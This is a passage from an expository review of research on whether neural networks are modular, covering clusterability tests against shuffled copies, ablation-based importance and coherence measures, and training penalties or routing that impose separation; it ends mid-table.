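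Filan and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Only 10 of 50 networks passed, and nine of these had both dropout and pruning. Pruned networks with dropout as their only regularization had an average n-cut of 6.341, against 7.977 for their shuffled copies. This reduction of about a fifth was one of the largest in the paper. But unpruned networks without any regularization scored 8.189 against 3.819, so they were far harder to divide than their copies. Dropout was standard practice for such networks, as the researchers point out, but pruning was not.

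Dense networks with an L1 penalty fail the comparison just as badly. In the pruned MNIST networks, 84 percent of a cluster's weight leads out of it, and shuffling lowers that to 23 percent. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few strong weights among many negligible ones. When shuffling scatters the strong weights at random, they form small groups with almost nothing between them, which the algorithm can separate by cutting very little weight. In a trained network, the strong weights have to join into paths that carry information from the input to the output. This structure connects the network, which makes it harder to divide into clusters.

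Trained neurons can differ greatly in their total weight, and shuffling a whole layer erases those differences along with any grouping. A gap between a network and its shuffled copies, in either direction, could therefore come from a few neurons being much more strongly connected than others. Newman's *Q* partly avoids this problem because its chance term keeps every neuron's total weight. A shuffle that also kept these totals would be a better test of whether neurons form groups, but neither of the shuffles that Filan and colleagues used keeps them.

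The exact number of clusters matters less, unless it is two. In a separate experiment on 40 pruned dense networks, with 320 shuffled copies of each, 37 networks scored better than all their copies with 4 clusters, all 40 did with 7, 39 did with 10, and none did with 2. We should expect the two-cluster result if, as the previous section suggested, the algorithm then merely separates early layers from late ones. A cut between two layers severs all the weight in one matrix, and shuffling within layers changes neither that total nor the volume on either side, so the network and its copies get exactly the same score. The two-cluster result is therefore no evidence for modularity and no good evidence against it.

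### What makes a network more clusterable than its copies

Training could raise clusterability by adjusting weights repeatedly, whether or not the network learns anything. To test this, Filan and colleagues generated 60,000 images of random pixels and gave each a random label from 0 to 9. Their dense networks couldn't learn these labels and stayed at chance, about 10 percent correct. Before pruning, their n-cuts were no lower than those of untrained networks. After pruning, the n-cuts of networks trained without dropout averaged 9.336, against 9.326 for their shuffled copies, and none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference.

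They then made the task learnable by cutting it to 3,000 random images and training for longer. Without dropout, all ten networks memorized every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with a lower average score (8.746 against 9.154). With dropout, the networks mostly failed to memorize the labels, averaging 21 percent accuracy, and six of the ten passed the same comparison. So relative clusterability appears when a network learns, not merely because training has changed its weights.

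But the experiment also weakens the natural interpretation of the main result, that a network becomes clusterable because its task has parts, such as recognizing loops and recognizing straight strokes, and the network handles them separately. In networks that memorized random labels for random pixels, the gap between the networks and their copies was 0.41, larger than the gap of 0.30 in comparable networks trained on real digits. Random pixels with random labels have no such parts, so the clusters in the memorizing networks can't reflect a natural division of the task.

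In other experiments, Filan and colleagues tried to build such a division into the task. Each input in the "halves" datasets consists of two images squeezed side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network must identify that class. In the other, the images have independent classes, and the answer is the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so a 7 beside a 6 should give 3. The second version rewards a network that processes each half separately and combines the results only at the end, so they expected it to produce more clusterable networks.

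Training on different images did make networks more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. All 20 networks trained on different images passed, compared with 13 of 20 trained on matching ones. The effect was strong for pruned networks on digits, where the gap between networks and copies grew from 0.11 to 0.72. On clothing the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the absolute n-cut was higher with different images. The two versions also differ in difficulty, since networks got about 99 percent of matching digits right but about 92 percent of the sums. Memorizing noise also produces clusterability, so some of the effect might come from having more to learn rather than from having two tasks.

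Convolutional networks needed a different design, because their channels respond to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. Filan and colleagues therefore put the two images into separate input channels, like the color channels of a photograph, and called the result a "stack". The effect was weak in these networks. Four of 20 networks trained on different images passed, all of them unpruned, and none of those trained on matching images did.

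A more mathematical task gave one of the clearest positive results. Dense networks received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to calculate 512 polynomials at once, comprising all the sums that can be formed from the nine terms $x^iy^j$ with *i* and *j* equal to 0, 1 or 2. A network could calculate each term once and reuse it across outputs. Of 30 networks, 28 were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. With plain training and pruning, the networks scored 8.009 against 9.301 for their copies, a reduction of 14 percent. Even with an L1 penalty, eight of ten networks were more clusterable than all their copies, so the penalty doesn't always make networks less clusterable than their copies.

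Mixed datasets produced no such gain. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If regions of a network specialized in different kinds of input, networks trained on the mixture should have had lower n-cuts than those trained on either dataset alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell in between. Pruned networks scored 8.880 on digits, 7.361 on lines and 7.955 on the mixture. Giving digits and lines separate sets of labels should have made specialization easier, but the score was 8.26. The comparison uses only absolute n-cuts, so differences in the distribution of weights may have affected it, and the line images were artificial. Still, the result does not support the idea that networks process unrelated kinds of input in separate regions.

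Ordinary training may not reward a network for staying divided. To test whether a more divided network could work equally well, Filan and colleagues changed the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the others by 0.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. After ordinary training on MNIST and pruning, the n-cut was 5.750, compared with 9.200 for the shuffled copies. About 48 percent of a cluster's weight led out of it, compared with 74 percent after the usual start, and test accuracy was almost unchanged. Dense networks can therefore do this task with much cleaner divisions than they normally acquire. A milder version of the method had little effect in convolutional networks. The small ones passed the comparison with shuffled copies only before pruning, and none of the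 ten VGG networks passed.

Their other method, the eigenvalue penalty described in the previous section, also shows why the baseline is necessary. In small unpruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.020 to 8.93, but the shuffled copies' average fell further, to 8.14, and only one network in ten beat all of its copies. The penalty had mostly changed the distribution of weights. When they also pruned the networks, seven of ten beat all of their copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

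### A change of title and a later test

The claims became narrower as the work progressed. The first version of the early paper, from March 2020, was titled *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. A revision renamed it *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, an important change because few people prune their networks this way. Its final abstract attributes the effect to training and pruning together. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) then found that unpruned dense networks are also more clusterable than their shuffled copies, though by a small margin, and that pruning doesn't help small convolutional networks. Its title drops both "surprisingly" and "modular", and it concludes only that clusterability is common, "giving hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

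These results come from image classifiers of 2021 or earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, repeated the test on DeiT-III, an image-classifying transformer from 2022. Each of its 12 blocks contains a dense part with one hidden layer. Zhang divided each dense part into 12 clusters, as before, and compared its n-cut with those of 20 shuffled copies. On average, the original n-cut was 0.27 lower. The copies varied by only about 0.002, so the difference is highly statistically significant, but it amounts to little more than two percentage points of edge weight. The gap was 0.45 in the earliest blocks and mostly below 0.2 in the last four.

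Pruning increased the gap, as it had in the older dense networks. After Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights and retrained the network to recover its accuracy, the gap was 0.54. At 90 percent it was 1.03, though the network had lost about 20 points of accuracy. Retraining without pruning left the gap at 0.27, so the extra training wasn't responsible. With the stricter shuffle, which keeps the pattern of surviving connections, the gaps were only 0.33 and 0.48, so much of the added structure came from which weights were removed.

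There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. First, after pruning, about 40 percent of the clusters each contained less than 1 percent of a block's nodes, compared with 20 percent before. Since the n-cut counts every cluster equally, these tiny clusters can affect it far more than their size warrants. Second, a third of the nodes in Zhang's graphs are coordinates of the residual stream, and comparing with shuffled copies doesn't remove the rotation problem described in the previous section.

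Zhang found that the statistical effect extends to at least one transformer and that pruning can strengthen it. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model, or on any network first released in 2025 or 2026. Zhang also checked whether the more modular weights came with simpler computation by looking for the smallest set of components that could reproduce the network's decisions about a given class of image. In the pruned networks, these sets were no smaller than in the original and overlapped just as much between classes.

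## Testing whether clusters of neurons have a function

A clear division in a network's weights doesn't show that the clusters do anything in particular, since even networks that had memorized random labels divided more easily than their shuffled copies. Hod and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) therefore tested the clusters directly. They start from an ideal modular network, in which the overall task depends on every sub-task, a single group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. Removing any group from such a network would do serious damage, which the study calls importance, and the neurons in a group would all respond to related features of the input, which it calls coherence. Both are stand-ins for function that a computer can measure without anyone inspecting every cluster by hand.

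### Clusters and random groups

Hod and colleagues cluster each network in four ways, combining two ways of building the graph with two ways of dividing it. The graph's edges come either from the weights, as before, or from the neurons' activity. In the activity version, the strength of the edge between two neurons is their squared Spearman correlation over a set of images, measured before the ReLU. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is high whenever one neuron's activity rises consistently with the other's, even if the relationship isn't linear. Because the correlation is squared, two neurons whose activity always changes in opposite directions get as strong an edge as two whose activity rises and falls together. Spectral clustering then divides either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, using that layer's connections to adjacent layers.

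A cluster from the whole-network version can span several layers, and early layers respond to very different things from late ones. Hod and colleagues therefore split every cluster by layer and test each piece separately. (In the rest of this section, "cluster" means one of these single-layer pieces.) They compare each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and exclude clusters that consist of a single neuron or a whole layer.

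The random groups are essential because removing any group of neurons usually does some harm. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating a targeted set of hidden states lowered the models' accuracy on a test of grammar, but ablating random hidden states lowered it by almost the same amount, so the drop is little evidence that the targeted states handle grammar.

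### Measuring importance and coherence

A cluster's importance is how much accuracy the network loses on test images when the researchers ablate the cluster by setting every weight into and out of its neurons to zero. If accuracy falls from 98 to 91 percent, the cluster's importance is 7 percentage points.

The class range, one of three measures of coherence, comes from the same ablation. Hod and colleagues calculate the accuracy lost on each class of image, then subtract the smallest loss from the largest. If ablating a cluster lowers accuracy by 20 points on images of the digit 4 and by 2 points on images of the digit 1, and the losses on all other digits fall in between, the range is 18. A large range suggests that the cluster matters more for some classes than for others.

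To compute the visualization score, which doesn't involve ablation, an optimization procedure adjusts the pixels of an image to make the cluster's neurons as active as possible. The score is the total size of their activations at the end. If one image can strongly activate the whole cluster, its neurons probably respond to related features. The third measure is the entropy of the network's output on this image, which is low when the network assigns nearly all its probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. Low entropy suggests that the cluster contributes to predicting a particular class.

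### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

To combine the results for a network's clusters, Hod and colleagues use two summaries that can point in opposite directions. The Fisher statistic depends only on ranks. Each cluster takes a place *i* from 1 to 20 among itself and its 19 random groups, with 1 for the most important or most coherent. The place becomes a percentile, $p=(i-0.5)/20$, and for *n* clusters the statistic is

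$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p_j$$

A cluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum, one in tenth place adds 0.74, and one in last place adds 0.03. If clusters were no different from random groups, every place would be equally likely and the average would be 0.98. A higher value means unusually many clusters rank near the top. Since first place adds so much, a few top-ranked clusters can raise the statistic well above 0.98 while most others rank in the lower half.

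The effect measure uses the size of the difference. If *x* is the cluster's value and μ is the average of its random groups, each cluster scores

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

and the effect measure is the average over all clusters. A cluster that matches its random groups scores 1. One whose removal does no harm scores 0, and no cluster can score more than 2.

The two summaries disagree in a VGG network that Hod and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. When they clustered the whole network by its weights, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50, but the effect measure was only 0.682. This can happen when some clusters matter unusually much but the typical cluster matters less than a random group. For example, suppose three of ten clusters each rank first and do three times as much damage as the average random group, while the other seven each rank twelfth and do a fifth as much. The Fisher statistic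 is then 1.49 and the effect measure is 0.68.

The same example shows a weakness in the effect measure. Together, the ten clusters do 4 percent *more* damage than random groups, yet they score far below 1, because a cluster that does triple the damage scores only 0.5 above 1, while a harmless one scores a full point below it. When damage varies widely, even random groups would average below 1. If half of them did no damage and half did twice the average, they would score 0 and 1.33, for an average of 0.67. A low effect measure for importance is therefore good evidence that many clusters do little damage, but poor evidence that clusters do less damage overall than random groups.

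### What the tests found

Hod and colleagues tested small dense and convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 network, and three classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. For the first three designs they trained five networks each and averaged the results. These are the Fisher statistics for clusterings of the whole network, where chance would give 0.98:

| Network | Clustered by | Importance | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
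|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, digits | Weights | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Dense, digits | Activity | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional, digits | Activity | 1.73 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activity | 1.40 | 0.97 | 2.34 | 1.08 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
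| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activity | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Activity | – | – | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 1.13 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Activity | 1.30 | 0.92 | – | – |

Important clusters are clearly more common than expected by chance. The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of 20 combinations of network and method, including the layer-by-layer clusterings, after correction for multiple testing. The effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of them, four of which involved VGG-16. Its highest value was 1.205, and disabling a single cluster with that score would do about one and a half times the damage of disabling an average random group.

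Clusters also tend to respond to related features. The visualization score was significantly high in 15 of 20 combinations, and four of the five failures were in the small convolutional networks. In VGG-19, one image could excite clusters roughly 10 to 20 percent more than random groups. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activity were excited about twice as much as random groups.

Some of this coherence follows from how the clusters were made. Clustering by activity groups neurons that the same images excite, so it isn't surprising that a single image can excite them all. Clustering by weights is less circular, but it also tends to group neurons that respond alike. The weight graph has no edges between neurons in the same layer, so they end up together mainly because they connect strongly to the same neurons in the neighboring layers, and neurons with the same inputs often have similar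 responses. The visualization score therefore confirms that the clusters aren't arbitrary, but gives little evidence that each one carries out a separate step of the computation.

The results for classes were mostly negative. The class range was significantly high in only two of 20 combinations, both in the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights, and the output entropy was significantly low in at most four. In VGG-16, the class range had a Fisher statistic of 0.49, so ablating a cluster usually damaged the classes more evenly than ablating a random group did. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) calls the lack of class-specific structure a negative result. He sees some tension between it and the standard view that neurons learn features people can recognize, because some of those features should matter more for some classes. For instance,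 a group of neurons that detects wheels should matter more for trucks than for cats.

One explanation is that these clusters detect features that every class needs, such as edges or textures. A cluster like that could have a function without favoring any class. The class range is also a crude measure, because it depends only on the two most extreme classes, even when there are a thousand. But the clustering may also group neurons in ways that don't match their functions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) started from tasks instead, picking the neurons that contributed most to each of 46 tasks in six language models. Ablating the neurons picked for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 percent but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. The comparison is loose, because these were different networks and the categories were much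 broader than image classes. Still, the result shows that researchers can find specialized neurons in networks that weren't designed to be modular, at least when they know which function to look for.

Clustering neurons by their weights worked about as well overall as clustering them by their activity. This surprised Hod and colleagues, since the weights contain no record of how the network behaves on real images. Clustering by weights did better on importance in the dense networks and VGG-16, while clustering by activity did better in the small convolutional networks. Clustering by activity also did much better on the visualization score in the CIFAR-10 network. The number of clusters mattered less. Clustering by weights in the CIFAR-10 network gave Fisher statistics for importance of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.50 with 8, 12 and 16 clusters.

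*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper that combines this study with the earlier work on clusterability, describes image classifiers as often "highly clusterable and locally specialized". The claim about specialization is too strong. The tests support it for only a minority of clusters, and for features of the input but hardly at all for classes.

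### Redundant neurons

If several neurons do nearly the same thing, clustering will probably put them together. Removing the cluster then removes every copy, while removing a random group of the same size takes out single neurons whose duplicates remain in the network. The cluster would look important and coherent just because its members are duplicates. Hod and colleagues regard this as a less interesting kind of specialization and give two reasons to think it doesn't account for all their results.

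Their first reason is that clustering by activity should find duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet its clusters weren't reliably more important or coherent. This is reasonable but indirect. For the second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a penalty on squared weights, both of which encourage a network to spread information over many neurons. They report that the clusters in these networks were often more important and coherent, not less. But the published numbers can't support this argument, because the table of visualization results for these networks repeats the numbers from the table of ablation results. At least one of the tables must be wrong, and Filan's thesis has the same problem.

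Duplicates outside the cluster cause the opposite error, making a cluster with a real function look unimportant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words that start with a vowel after "an". They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted next-word probabilities don't change and grows as they move further from the original. With most of the other neurons in those layers already off, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The researchers call this "redundant voting".

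Hod and colleagues' procedure would miss a group like this, even if the clustering algorithm found it. The procedure would split the group by layer into six single neurons and then exclude them. Testing them one at a time would show almost no damage anyway. The split makes the comparison with random groups fair, but it also prevents the tests from measuring the joint effect of neurons in different layers.

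Unlike Hod and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues also tested whether a group was sufficient, by keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. The six neurons passed when kept with four others that rank among the most important for more than 20 percent of text samples. These ten neurons preserved most predictions after "an" without the other 86,000 or so in their layers. Passing both the removal test and this one is much stronger evidence of a function than importance alone, but uncommon. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed for at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the text samples, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline.

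The backup heads described earlier are one case of what *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before any ablation. In four language models, they altered the one or two neurons that contributed most to judging a statement true or false, then measured how 81 later components responded. The contributions of 68 changed in proportion to the alteration, and 52 of these had already been opposing the original signal before the alteration. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, so the model's answer changes less than it otherwise would. A cluster's low importance could therefore mean that another part of the network duplicates its function, or only that other neurons normally oppose it.

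The damage from an ablation is thus more useful for finding the clusters that contribute most than for measuring exactly how much each contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out after partial repair. That favors a rank-based statistic, like Fisher's, over one based on the size of the damage. But all this evidence comes from language models, so it doesn't show how much compensation occurs in image classifiers.

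### Replacing activations with zero

An ablation can also exaggerate a cluster's importance. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 for every image. The activation doesn't help distinguish one image from another, but the next layer's weights and biases were trained with that nearly constant input. Setting the activation to zero shifts the total input to each neuron in the next layer and may cause errors, while setting it to its average would do almost no harm.

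*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing activations can push a model far from its usual range of activations, whereas replacing them with their average or with activations from another input keeps it closer to that range. These replacements remove only the information that varies between inputs, which is usually what researchers want to test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms the model least, so less of the damage comes from an unsuitable replacement value.

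Setting activations to zero is less unusual in Hod and colleagues' networks than in a transformer's residual stream. A ReLU neuron often outputs zero anyway, and dropout trained the CIFAR-10 network to work with some units switched off. But dropout removes scattered neurons, whereas ablating a cluster silences many related ones together.

Comparing clusters with random groups removes part of the problem, because the researchers set the random groups' activations to zero too. But the random groups match the cluster in size and layer, not in how active or strongly connected their neurons are. If clustering tends to gather strongly connected neurons, zeroing a cluster will disturb the next layer more than zeroing a random group, whether or not the cluster's neurons share a function. The shuffled copies in the previous section had a similar flaw, since they didn't preserve each neuron's total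 weight. Repeating the ablations with average activations instead of zeros, or choosing random groups with similar activity, would show how much of the measured importance comes from this disturbance.

### A way to choose what to study

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. It isn't designed to identify what a group does or how groups work together, and the researchers acknowledge that importance and coherence may not correspond to a function that people can understand.

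Coherence is particularly easy to overinterpret because neurons can respond to something without being needed for it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites an example from multilingual language models. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that were active mainly for one language, but when Le and Li (2026) intervened on such neurons, the neurons scored close to zero on a measure of how specifically the language depended on them. A high visualization score has the same limitation, since it measures what activates a cluster, not how the rest of the network uses the cluster's output.

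Even as a screen, the method is better at judging a whole network than at picking out individual clusters. With 19 random groups for comparison, one cluster in 20 will rank first by luck, or about five in a network with 100 clusters. A high Fisher statistic shows that more clusters rank first than luck would explain, but it doesn't identify which ones did so by luck. Comparing the best candidates with several hundred new random groups would rule out most of the lucky ones, but it would require many more ablations.

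Researchers would still have to find out what the remaining clusters do. A cluster that compared possible plans and one that detected edges might well both be important and coherent, so researchers couldn't use either measure to tell them apart.

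## Whether separating the wiring separates the functions

Hod and colleagues took the clusters that training produced and looked for functions in them. Researchers can also impose a division on a network's wiring and check whether its functions then divide along the same line. This tests whether a clean division in the weights, as measured by a very low n-cut, is good evidence that the clusters do different jobs.

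### Two groups joined by a few connections

In the two-group network that Béna and Goodman built, each group is fully connected inside but has only a fraction *p* of the possible connections to the other. Each group sees its own digit for a few time steps. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether one is odd and the other even. For this network, Newman's *Q* depends only on *p*:

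$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

*Q* runs from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when the groups are separate. This version counts connections without weighting them by strength.

They scored how closely each group's activity was linked to each digit, in three ways. For the first, they froze the network and trained a probe to name a digit from one group's activations. For the second, they trained a new readout to name the digits from both groups together, then silenced one group and recorded the lost accuracy. The third compares a group's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit, and is high if they are unusually similar. They rescaled each score so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and subtracted the score for the second digit from the score for the first. If this difference is $F^0$ for one group and $F^1$ for the other, the specialization of the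 network is

$$F=\frac{|F^0-F^1|}{2}$$

Suppose a probe predicts a group's own digit correctly 91 percent of the time and the other digit 46 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.4. If the other group also scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.4 on the other, *F* is 0.5.

With 25 units in each group, all three measures showed weak specialization even when *Q* was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum. A *Q* of 0.4 means that *p* is 0.11, which leaves about 69 connections in each direction for a job that needs one bit. At that level, only a tenth of each group's outgoing connections lead to the other group. In Filan and colleagues' dense networks, divided into 12 clusters, the share of weight leaving a cluster was rarely below 70 percent. These two shares aren't strictly comparable, but ordinary networks are clearly far less separated than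 these groups were when they began to specialize.

The threshold depends on how one measures specialization. Using 100 units per group, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that two measures began to rise only after *Q* passed 0.49, when about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. A third measure, based on learned weight masks, rose substantially from a *Q* of about 0.4.

A newly trained readout is a flawed measure of specialization because it can succeed without the group having computed anything useful, as the 2021 paper noted. With an unrestricted readout, the researchers got excellent digit recognition even from groups whose recurrent weights were random and untrained. They therefore passed each group's output through a layer of five neurons, too narrow to carry much of the original image. But the later probing and ablation measures also rely on new readouts, so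 a group that merely received the other digit would look unspecialized.

### How resources and the task change the answer

In the later paper, Béna and Goodman varied the size of the groups, the number of connections between them and how often the two digits were the same. Specialization was weaker when the digits often matched, because one group's digit then helped predict the other's. It was stronger when the groups had to recognize letters from two separate sets, so that learning one task helped less with the other.

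Scarcity also encouraged specialization, but the resource that mattered depended on the inputs. When each group received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between groups. When both groups received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended on the size of the groups. They divided the work only when each was too small to recognize both digits alone. Networks with the same *Q* can therefore specialize to different degrees, depending on what the groups receive and how much they can compute.

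Specialization also changed while the network processed a single pair of digits. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the groups communicated. It kept falling when the images were noisy, because each time step then brought new information. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times, and a group whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other digit. The wiring stayed the same throughout, so no structural measure could have tracked these changes.

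Some of the apparent lack of specialization may come from looking for the wrong functions. When each group had its own output and the more confident output determined the answer, one group often came to decide most answers while the other supplied context. The deciding group needed information about both digits, so the measures rated it as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and supplying context could count as separate functions. They also looked only at the two groups they had built, so they would have missed a specialized set of units spread across both.

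### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, imposed separation on more familiar networks. Their measure, clusterability or *C*, is the share of a weight matrix's squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\delta(u_i,v_j)}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is the cluster of neuron *i* on one side of the matrix, $v_j$ is the cluster of neuron *j* on the other, and δ is 1 when the two clusters match and 0 otherwise. With *k* equal clusters and no structure, *C* would be about 1/*k*.

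Golechha and colleagues first measured ordinarily trained networks, choosing the clusters with a version of spectral clustering. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a *C* of about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters but 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. They conclude that the clusters in ordinary networks are highly entangled, but the comparison with chance is rough because unequal cluster sizes raise the chance level. If the clusters held 72 and 28 percent of the neurons on each side, *C* would be 0.60 with no structure. The published algorithm also clusters the two sides of a matrix in separate runs of k-means and shows no step for matching the resulting clusters. A poor match would make *C* too low.

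To separate the clusters, they added *C* to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, and λ sets the weight given to separation. Training now lowers the total by weakening connections between clusters relative to those inside them. For most experiments, the researchers divided the neurons into four equal blocks in advance, because the clusters found by the algorithm gave no lasting advantage. This fixed the boundaries but left the function of each block to training.

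They applied the method to dense networks on handwritten digits, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text, and a Gemma model on chemistry questions. The wiring separated easily. Pythia's *C* rose to 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four, and the addition transformer solved its task with every component completely divided.

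They then ran two tests on each cluster. The "on" test set the activations of all the other clusters to zero to see whether the cluster was sufficient. The "off" test silenced only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, and another could recognize ships almost on its own. Blocks of an ordinary network also specialized in particular classes, so specialization alone isn't evidence that the penalty caused it.

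The language models gave no better result. Gemma's clusters hardly specialized in categories of chemistry question, with or without the penalty, and the penalized model performed worse. The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite readings of the same chart. According to the main text, one or two clusters could handle most examples alone in the penalized model. According to the appendix, the chart counts the clusters that failed alone, which would mean that three of the four succeeded on many examples.

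The penalty produced smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that a network didn't need for a given image class, then counted the remaining weights. In CIFAR-10 networks, these circuits averaged 61 percent more weights without the penalty than with it. The penalty can't have achieved this just by deleting weights between clusters, because these are a tiny share of the network. (Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 of them among 271,424 weights. Four equal clusters in a layer of 64 by 64 connections would give 3,072, which is still only about 1 percent.) Smaller circuits could make a network easier to study, but they don't show that clusters have different functions, because two classes can both have small circuits and still share most of them.

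An earlier version of this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024), reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 labels. The 2025 abstract keeps only "smaller" and adds that clustered models do not specialize more by task. Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint in July 2025 and directed readers to the newer paper, explaining that the content and authors had changed too much for an ordinary revision.

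Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest two reasons why the penalty failed to produce specialization. First, the clusters may still be too well connected. *C* is computed from squared weights, so many weak connections barely affect it. If weights inside and between Pythia's four clusters vary in similar proportions, a *C* of 0.97 means that a typical connection between clusters is about a ninth as strong as one inside. There are three times as many connections between clusters, so together they would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight. Second, the penalty separates clusters within individual weight matrices rather than along whole paths through a network. In the CIFAR-10 network, every cluster receives features from the entire image, which resembles the shared-input arrangement in which Béna and Goodman found less specialization.

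### Separate functions without separate wiring

The reverse also seems to occur, with functions separating when the wiring doesn't. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 simple tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a network can use the same neurons for several of them. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and clustered the important ones by how much their activity varied during each task. In networks trained normally or with an L1 penalty, neurons from the same functional cluster were no closer together than in 10,000 random rearrangements. In a third set of networks, they penalized each connection in proportion to its length and sometimes swapped neurons' positions to shorten the wiring. Neurons with similar functions then ended up close together, with no loss of performance.

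Liu and colleagues describe the first two kinds of network as having functional modules without anatomical ones. The evidence that anatomical modules are absent is weaker than this suggests, because the paper's two tests measure where neurons are, not how strongly they connect. As Liu and colleagues point out, without a penalty on distance, nothing pushed related neurons to be neighbors. The functional clusters in an ordinary network might be scattered but still have strong internal connections. An n-cut, which doesn't depend on position, could settle this.

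Still, the third network shows that wiring and function can correspond when training rewards short connections. *Growing Brains* gives a practical reason to want this, since groups that exist only in the activity may reflect correlations in the inputs and disappear when those change. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty on connection length to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to choose, and adds methods for extracting functionally relevant modules. But these results don't show that wiring and function correspond in networks trained without such a penalty.

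Rossigneux argues that modules should come from routing rather than from the structure of the weights. In the proposed method, Sparse Competitive Modules, a layer consists of several blocks of neurons, and each input activates only the block that responds to it most strongly. Two additional training terms, which don't use the image labels, reward a clear choice of block for each input and even use of blocks across inputs. The weights can connect any block to any block in the next layer, so a graph method might find no division.

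Rossigneux compared this routing method with Golechha and colleagues' penalty on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, using four blocks. The test measured the mutual information between the most active block and the image's class, which could be at most 1.39. It was 0.036 in ordinary networks, 0.049 with the clusterability penalty and 0.649 with routing, while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. The penalty thus failed to produce specialization in a second group's experiment as well. The comparison favors routing, though, because routing's training terms directly reward informative choices of block.

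An ablation test gave a less one-sided result. Rossigneux assigned each class to the block that was most often the most active for it, silenced each block in turn, and compared the accuracy lost on the block's own classes with the loss on all others. These are the average losses in percentage points, from one trained network of each kind:

| Training | Layer | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
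|---|---|---|---|---|
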